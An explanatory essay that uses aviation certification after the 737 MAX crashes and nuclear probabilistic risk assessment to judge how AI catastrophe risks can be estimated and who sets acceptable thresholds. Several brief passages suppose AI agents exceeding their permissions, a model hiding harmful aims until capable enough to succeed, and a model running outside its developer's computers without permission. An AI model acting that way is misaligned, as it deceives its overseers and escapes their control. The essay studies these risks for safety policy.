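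This reply is a good defence of doing the calculations, but it also supports much of Downer's point about why anyone should believe them. The FAA justifies keeping its probability figures by appealing to safety in service, so the safety record is used to support the figures at least as much as it is predicted by them. Aviation has used calculation, fixed rules and accident investigation together for decades, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed. But a new technology that copied only the calculations would lack the service record that has validated them in aviation.

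### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft around the world.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down in those conditions. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents, a false reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA (2021) put the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues.

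According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's hazard assessment classified unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise it and correct it with the controls and an existing procedure. It tested this assumption in a simulator, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. The crews in the two accidents had to deal with those warnings as well, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

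The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. The test should have caused more concern, since Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Classifying the failure as "major" rather than "catastrophic" allowed it to happen far more often, as a rough calculation shows. By March 2019 there were nearly 400 of the aircraft. If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly about 430,000 hours in the 19 weeks between the two crashes. At the limit for a catastrophic failure, the fleet would have one about every 830 years. At the limit for a major failure, it could have four in those 19 weeks. The sensor's estimated failure rate could therefore have been right, and two false activations in less than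 five months would still have been within the allowed frequency. The fatal error was in judging how a false activation would affect the flight.

The same judgement also exempted MCAS from the ban on single failures, which applies only to catastrophic conditions. Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor as long as it expected pilots to cope. Aviation's two protections, the probability limit and the ban on single failures, were therefore less independent than they looked, because both relied on a hazard class that was judged rather than calculated. Anthropic's written risk case similarly depends on its claim about covert capabilities.

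Outside checks did not correct the mistake. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries examined the certification. Shepardson and Freed (2019) report in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that the panel found Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's description lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how strongly it could push the nose down. Polek (2019) reports in *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* that the FAA knew too little about the system and was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans properly.

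Learning from the first accident also failed to prevent the second. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This probabilistic estimate made the danger clear, but officials wrongly expected the fix to arrive before the next crash.

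These accidents are not straightforward evidence for Downer's theory, because Downer attributes them to avoidable design shortcomings, while the theory mainly concerns surprises that even careful engineers could not foresee. They also complicate the case for stable designs, because the MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, and its familiarity may have made a dangerous change look routine.

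The industry eventually learned from the crashes. Before the MAX returned to service, a group of experts reviewed Boeing's hazard assessments and asked for the final fault trees for the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers more clearly document their assumptions about pilots' response times. But the NTSB had recommended in 2014 that the FAA make sure manufacturers identified and justified their assumptions about new technology. The FAA did not publish guidance answering that recommendation until August 2024, more than five years after the second crash.

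### What AI has and what it lacks

AI developers gain experience faster than airlines do. People can use a popular service more times in a week than the world's airliners fly hours in a year. Companies disclose some of their incidents, as Anthropic did with the four break-ins, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas regulators took three days to ground the MAX worldwide. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

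Experience is less useful when the product keeps changing. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so when engineers find a crack in one wing, they know to inspect thousands of similar wings. Developers replace AI models within months. Some lessons carry over, such as the need to isolate tests from the internet, but a model's good record is much weaker evidence about its successor.

AI engineers also know of no equivalent to metal fatigue, which makes parts fail at measurable rates. Often they can reproduce a harmful answer but cannot say which internal values caused it, or what else those values might cause. A fault tree would work for a data centre's power supply much as it does for an aircraft. But a fault tree for the model running there would soon reach a branch such as "model pursues a harmful aim", and engineers could not find its probability by testing components.

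The most serious difference between aviation and AI is how much harm the first failure could do. Aviation became safe partly because people learned from terrible accidents, each of which killed only a tiny fraction of humanity. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an acceptable way to learn. Developers can learn safely only if smaller failures come first and have the same causes. That may well happen with careless agents that exceed their permissions, since companies already see minor versions of this. It is less likely with a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at causing harm, because its clean record would make it look safe.

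AI developers could already use one of aviation's practices for new systems. Where a manufacturer lacks the data to validate an assumption, the FAA asks for extra caution in the design or analysis, and may relax this once the system has a record in service. For example, mechanics might inspect a new part every 100 hours at first and every 500 hours later. An AI developer could likewise begin with few users, limited permissions and close monitoring, and remove restrictions only for uses in which the record is good. Such a record would justify trust in ordinary use, but any dangerous ability that the restrictions had kept out of use would still be untested when the developer lifted them.

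## Did probabilistic risk assessment make nuclear safety verifiable?

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each dangerous failure separately. Nuclear regulators went further and asked how likely a reactor's core is to melt from any cause. Engineers estimate this with probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into chains of events, gives each a probability and combines them into a total with an uncertainty range. SaferAI presents the history of this method as a model for AI because the early estimates were poor but later ones improved. After half a century, engineers can check many parts of such a calculation and use it to find a plant's weak points, but nobody has been able to confirm the total for any single plant.

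### From barriers to probabilities

The first American reactor regulators relied on distance. In the late 1940s, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people out of a circle around each reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the formula to a 250-megawatt reactor that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. That reactor needed a radius of five miles. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17 miles.

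Such circles were impractical, so designers came to rely on barriers. The fuel sat in metal tubes inside a steel vessel inside a containment building. Designers listed the worst accidents they considered credible, such as the break of a main cooling pipe, and added safety systems to cope with each. They expected the barriers to hold back the radioactivity even in the worst of these accidents. In 1966, experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could breach the containment. Fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it can melt through the floor. From then on, the case for safety had to be that a severe accident was very unlikely.

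Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster failed. In 1953, the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes whose probabilities could be combined. Within eight months, the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic results. Its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, and according to Bartel, the statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields. In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The highest figure is 100 million times the lowest, and Bartel considers the whole range impossibly optimistic.

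Pressure from Congress led to a new attempt in 1972. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead it. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Sixty people worked on the study over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The NRC, which had by then taken over regulating nuclear power, published the result in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

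### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree, which aircraft engineers also use, works backward from a system's failure to its causes. The team used event trees to list the possible accidents and fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches.

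Suppose a small cooling pipe breaks. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel is still producing heat and water is escaping through the break. Emergency pumps have to replace that water before the core is uncovered and melts. If they fail, the containment building is the last barrier. With invented numbers, the event tree might look like this:

| What happens after the break | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
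|---|---|---|
| Pumps work, core stays covered | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Pumps fail, core melts, containment holds | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | 9 in a million |
| Pumps fail, core melts, containment fails | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in a million |

The chance of core damage from this kind of break is the sum of the last two rows, or one in 100,000 per year.

A fault tree breaks down the pumps' one-in-100 chance of failure by cause. Suppose there are two pumps and only one is needed. Each fails to start 5% of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.25% of the time. Their shared power supply fails 0.5% of the time, and operators wrongly switch the pumps off another 0.25% of the time, which brings the total to 1%. The power supply contributes the most, so adding a second supply would help more than adding a third pump. That conclusion would hold even if all of these numbers were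 moderately wrong.

The figure for the operators is the hardest to estimate. If a misleading gauge made them switch the pumps off half the time, the chance of core damage from this break would be about one in 2,000 per year, 50 times the original estimate.

Rasmussen's team examined thousands of accident paths in this way. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The team acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every path, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the total.

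The executive summary made much stronger claims. It compared nuclear accidents with air crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. It gave a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out later cancers. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five in either direction.

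### Was a factor of five enough?

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain the uncertainty range around that estimate was too narrow.

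One calculation particularly annoyed them. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 affected all three rods, they would fail together once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

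√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Nothing about reactors favoured one average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred the team to report only an upper and a lower bound, provided both were realistic.

They also described a better way to estimate how often the whole shutdown system fails. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found that its shutdown system didn't work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Assuming monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system would fail about six of every 100,000 times it was needed. That is four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. One failure is weak evidence, but it gave engineers a reason to doubt a number in the study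 without a core having to melt. This part of the calculation therefore passes the first of the four checks, whether evidence available before a catastrophe could show the number wrong.

The range around the total fails the third check because it didn't account for known gaps. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. The team also concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little risk, but the reviewers weren't convinced. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

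The reviewers disagreed about how much an overlooked accident path might matter. Some thought such paths would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. At the time, the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above one in 100 per reactor-year. The figure in WASH-1400 was 200 times lower, and only the calculation supported a rate that low. On television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right even though there was no way of measuring whether they were.

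The NRC accepted the criticism on January 18, 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still wanted to use the method more widely. Staff could use it to rank accident paths or compare designs, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

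Some of the study's defenders thought its estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* judged that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. But it also judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so defenders and critics agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. A report by the electricity industry's research institute, cited in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), conceded less, finding that the error range was perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

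### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its normal cooling failed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The fuel began to melt, but the containment building held and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

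Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors mattered more, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. The team had not predicted the exact sequence. It had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer, and its list did not include operators turning off the pumps because they had misread a meter. Even so, the accident made the study relevant again after it had seemed finished, and the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes it as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

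The accident supported the study's account of how a core might melt, but not its estimate of how often. If American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied about a 2.5% chance of a melt by that point. The top of its range, one in 4,000, implied about a 12% chance. One accident can't establish the true rate, but this one suggested that the estimate was too low.

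### A goal for health and a benchmark for reactors

The accident also made it harder for the NRC to avoid saying how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a trial set of limits that the agency's independent advisers proposed in 1980. One goal was to limit large-scale fuel melting to no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures, the advisers doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, so they proposed a separate limit on large releases of radioactivity after a melt.

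In 1986, the NRC adopted goals for the health of people living near a plant:

- Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- Their risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

Cancer kills about two in 1,000 Americans a year, so the second goal allows about two deaths per million neighbours a year. To test a plant against this goal directly, analysts have to estimate how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it, how many people would leave in time and what the remaining dose would do to them. It is easier to stop the calculation at damage to the core. Core damage frequency, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, became the usual stand-in for the goal:

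0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02

A plant at the benchmark meets the cancer goal if a core-damage accident would give the average neighbour no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. Using the benchmark as a stand-in for the goal therefore depends on containment and evacuation working reasonably well. For accidents that could kill people quickly, the NRC also looks at the frequency of large early releases.

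The NRC points out that the goals were a policy statement and never a regulation, although they shaped later rules and guidance. They also don't cover environmental damage, so a plant could meet both goals and still make a region uninhabitable.

### Prediction and record

The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate, about two core-damage accidents should have happened in that time. How many did happen depends on what one counts:

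| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 accidents | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 accidents | 1 in 6,700 |
| The reactors damaged in those three accidents | 5 reactors | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus Fermi 1 (1966) and two at Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980), where some fuel melted | 8 reactors | 1 in 2,500 |

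Which accidents to count depends on the purpose. Someone who lives near an American reactor has a good reason to leave out Chernobyl, because its design was never used outside the Soviet Union and its successor states. An insurer that pays for wrecked reactors should count each of the three at Fukushima separately. The partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France were literally core damage, but they happened in early designs that few countries still use.

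If the benchmark rate were exactly right, three or more accidents would happen in 20,000 reactor-years about one time in three. The record of three accidents is therefore compatible with the benchmark. But even after decades of operation, the record is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any worldwide average from about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000, a 14-fold range.

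WASH-1400's figure of one in 20,000 looks better today than it did in 1979. American plants have since accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years without another accident like Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is 22%. But this record is a weak test of the original estimate, because plant owners changed their equipment and training after the accident, which made the plants safer than the ones Rasmussen's team studied.

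If each reactor has one accident per 10,000 years, the benchmark rate, the world's 450 reactors would have one about every 22 years (450 ÷ 10,000 = 0.045 a year). The 15 years without an accident since Fukushima are little evidence that reactors do better than the benchmark, because the chance of such a gap at that rate is about 50%.

Designers of the newest reactors calculate core damage frequencies of around one in a million per reactor-year or lower. By the rule of three, they would need three million reactor-years without core damage to confirm such a figure from experience. With 450 reactors of the new design, that would take more than 6,600 years.

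### What the calculations left out at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its emergency generators started as planned, but a tsunami then flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

Engineers had known for decades that losing all normal and backup power could lead to a meltdown. Rasmussen's team had identified this risk as important, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. The failures at Fukushima were in judging how likely a tsunami was to cause such a power loss and in acting on the warnings. In 2008, the plant's owner passed up opportunities to strengthen its tsunami defences.

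Early risk assessments concentrated on failures inside the plant, which can greatly understate the total risk. Suppose a reactor's own equipment would cause a meltdown once in 20,000 years, while a flood high enough to reach the generators comes once in 1,000 years and causes a meltdown half the time. The flood then adds a meltdown risk of one in 2,000 a year, ten times the risk from all internal failures. The flood estimate is also much less certain than a pump's failure rate, because it depends on a few centuries of written records and on geologists' interpretation of old sediments.

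Risk is usually stated per reactor-year, which also obscures the danger of several reactors failing together. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled three reactors, much as volcanic ash had stopped all four engines of the Boeing 747. The reactors also shared a site and a workforce, so the explosion at Unit 1 hampered work on the others.

The accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation has killed few of them, if any. It might look fairly minor by the measure in the American safety goals. People who had to abandon their towns are unlikely to agree, and we can't use a proxy for deaths to determine whether their loss was acceptable.

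Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana go further and conclude that reactor safety assessments of this kind are untestable. If Downer is right that aviation's figures are credible because of long service with similar designs, reactor figures are harder to trust, because there are only about 450 reactors, built to many different designs, and serious accidents are decades apart. People can also explain each accident away. If Chernobyl doesn't count because of its design and Fukushima doesn't count because of its regulators, only Three Mile Island is left, and no accident abroad could ever show that an American estimate was wrong.

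Their criticism is convincing for the very low totals that designers calculate for new reactors. It is too strong for the benchmark of one in 10,000, which the worldwide record has tested to within about a factor of ten. If there had been 20 accidents instead of three, the benchmark would be indefensible as a description of the world's reactors.

### Using the parts without trusting the total

The best evidence offered by engineers who defend risk assessment is the repairs it has led to. They usually don't ask anyone to believe its estimate of the total risk. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the affected plants had dealt with the problem. This was worth doing whether the true risk of a melt was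 one in 2,000 or one in 200,000.

Criticism also led to better models. After the Lewis review, the NRC funded research on earthquakes, fires and human error, the areas where WASH-1400 had been weakest. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz is not neutral, since he has spent his career in the field, but he had also signed the original criticism.

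Regulators never let the total replace other protections. The NRC's 1995 policy supports using risk assessment alongside fixed requirements and several layers of defence. If the calculation is wrong about the pumps, the plant still has a containment building. An AI developer that cited the nuclear precedent to justify releasing a model based on a probability alone would be leaving out these other protections.

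Even a comparison can mislead if the model omits something important. An analyst who leaves out tsunamis can rank every valve correctly and still give the owner no reason to build a higher wall. Well before Fukushima, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, raised a further problem with comparisons between plants. Risk estimates for plants of the same design had differed by a factor of 13, and a recalculation reduced the gap to a factor of two. The group blamed the NRC for requiring plant owners to do the calculations without setting minimum standards. It also objected that the studies ignored the used fuel stored in pools at the plants.

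Agreement within a factor of two is good for this field, and far better than the agreement among AI estimates. But the second of the four checks is whether assessors agree when they work independently, and these figures converged only after someone had noticed the gap between them. They may now agree because they are right, or only because they rest on the same assumptions.

The fourth check is the decision, which determines how much this matters. If two repairs cost the same and one removes ten times as much risk as the other, an error of a factor of three won't change the choice. But it could matter a great deal for a plant whose estimated risk is just below a limit.

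### What AI lacks by comparison

Rasmussen's team began with a lot of information about parts. Pumps, valves and pipes also fail in ordinary power stations and chemical plants, so the team could use failure rates from those industries where nuclear data were thin. Lewis and colleagues considered this the best anyone could do, although conditions in a reactor accident may be harsher. AI models aren't assembled from such parts, so their developers have no failure rates to take from other industries.

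Reactor engineers could also rely on settled physics. They know how much heat the fuel produces after shutdown and at what temperature it melts. Rasmussen's team concluded that a large release of radioactivity could happen only if fuel melted, so almost every serious accident had to involve that one event. This may not cover every case, as the critics argue about storage pools, but it still made the problem far more manageable. The routes to an AI catastrophe share no such event. For loss of control, a model running without permission outside its developer's computers might come close, and a company could count near misses. But that count would not show whether a model had helped somebody make a pathogen.

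The third difference is that nuclear regulators have more access. NRC inspectors work at every American nuclear plant, and the agency can demand records or order a reactor to shut down. METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's internal evidence in 2026, but under terms the company had agreed to, and the public saw less. A government could pass a law giving an AI regulator similar powers, but the law couldn't create the missing failure data or theory, so the inspectors would start with fewer tools than nuclear inspectors had in 1975.

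## Whose tolerance for risk decides whether a model is released?

Even if every expert agreed that releasing a certain AI model carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, someone would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit and to whom. A public commission made that judgement for American nuclear reactors by adopting safety goals. AI developers' executives mostly make it for their own models, under laws that require them to assess the risks but seldom set a limit on them.

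### One risk, two break-even points

An invented example shows why it matters who decides. A company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion by releasing a new model. Society as a whole, including the company, would gain $200 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, but the company can't lose more than its own value. Each breaks even at the risk where its expected loss equals its gain:

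company: $50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5%

society: $200 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.2%

If the risk of catastrophe is between 0.2% and 5%, the company can expect to gain from releasing the model even though society can expect to lose. At 1%, the expected gain for the company is $40 billion and the expected loss for society is $800 billion. A better estimate wouldn't resolve this conflict, because both sides already accept the 1% figure. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't resolve it either, because a company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay $100 trillion in damages.

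The company also has less reason to wait than society does. Suppose six months of extra safety work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.05% but halve both gains. Society would go from an expected loss of $800 billion to an expected gain of $50 billion. The company's expected gain would fall from $40 billion to $24.5 billion, so it would do better to release the model at once.

Real executives have more to lose than their shares, because the catastrophe would harm them and their families too. Some also care about safety for its own sake. Even so, a company that follows its financial interest will accept a much higher risk than the public should.

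### Three ways to set a limit

One approach is to infer a limit from what people already do. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) by comparing the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits. Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those that others impose on them, and that the acceptable risk rises steeply with the benefit. But behaviour doesn't always reveal a preference, since someone may drive to work because there is no bus, or without knowing how dangerous the road is.

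A public body can also set the limit. British safety regulators use two limits, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures for nuclear power. If a plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This requirement gives operators a reason to keep improving after they have met the upper limit, though critics call it vague.

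Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. British guidance from 2001 treats an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged across countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

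The third approach is to ask the people who would bear the risk for their consent. Surgeons do this before an operation, and the patient can refuse. But an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used a chatbot, and if each of them had to agree, any one person could block every release. The practical substitutes are political, such as elections, public consultations and compensation for those who bear the most risk. These give people some influence over a risk that others create, but they fall short of individual consent.

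The choice of method can matter more than the estimate. The rough calculations below apply existing limits to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so each person's risk of dying from it is a tenth of its probability. Regulators did not write these limits with such an event in mind.

| Starting point | Highest acceptable chance of the catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| Britain's unacceptable level for one person | 1 in 1,000 |
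| Britain's broadly acceptable level for one person | 1 in 100,000 |
| Starr's ratio: a thousandth of an American's risk of dying on the road | 1 in 850,000 |
| The Dutch nuclear rule, under which ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely | 1 in 640 billion billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2% by 2050, or about one in 1,200 a year. That risk is just within the first limit and about 700 times over the third. It would also fail the British test for accidents with 50 or more deaths. No safety argument is reliable enough to show that anything meets the Dutch limit. Regulators can't simply copy a number from another industry, because the existing limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred million billion.

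### A risk threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. They recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on those. For example, a company might decide that its model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then estimate how much biological skill a model could have, with the planned safeguards, before the added risk exceeded that limit. That level of skill would become the capability threshold.

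A stated limit on risk shows outsiders how much risk the company will tolerate. When a company announces only a capability threshold, they can't tell whether it considers a one in 100 or a one in a million chance of disaster acceptable. A limit on risk also makes it harder for the company to see the estimate first and then declare it acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one person can skew the overall estimate. The second remedy brings back a problem that SaferAI acknowledged, which is that the overall estimate may not describe any coherent attack.

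A threshold also has to specify which risks it covers and over what period. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI company that sets ten separate limits of one in 10,000 is accepting a total risk of about one in 1,000. A limit for the next 12 months would suit a company's planning cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it could exclude the risk from a terrorist group that takes several years to make a weapon.

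The hardest part is weighing benefits against harm. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit justifies one death by looking at aviation, which has good accident data, and measuring benefit by airline revenue. The same method would undervalue an AI model that helped scientists cure a disease, because little of that benefit might become revenue for the developer. It could also overvalue a profitable model that mostly takes customers from its rivals. Koessler and colleagues therefore think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit on risk, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

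### What the companies have promised

Leading developers don't agree on which harms their frameworks should cover. OpenAI's April 2025 framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks as the most severe, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Neither company has set a maximum probability for these harms.

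At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on a model's release. They also judge whether the risk report, written by the company's experts, is adequate. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the danger anyway.

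Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy ended that promise. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, some of those recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. In place of the old promise, it has three commitments that depend on its competitors:

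- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If a rival adopts a much better precaution at a similar cost, it will try hard to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

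None of these commits Anthropic to a delay in a close race with a careless rival. Such a race is when competition is most dangerous, and it is Anthropic's stated reason for changing the policy. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to its executives at the time. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy has no gate a model must pass before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer does have to approve relevant release decisions, but the policy doesn't specify the level of risk at which the officer must refuse.

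Companies sometimes hold models back. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to make them generally available. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei estimates that the delay used up a significant part of the company's lead of several months. Both cases are good evidence that internal standards can outweigh commercial interests, but the companies had chosen those standards and could have changed them. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew.

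### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe the risk thresholds they use, but they choose the levels themselves. The law covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The British guidance uses the same number but pairs it with a probability to set a limit, which the California law does not do. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the law gives officials no power to block a release because the risk is too high.

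New York's RAISE Act comes into force on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the law became much more like California's and now focuses mainly on disclosure and incident reporting.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice agree to define levels of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable and allow a margin for uncertainty. They may proceed only if their model's risks are acceptable by these criteria. The company still proposes the limit but has to justify it to a regulator. The code is voluntary, but the underlying obligations are law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

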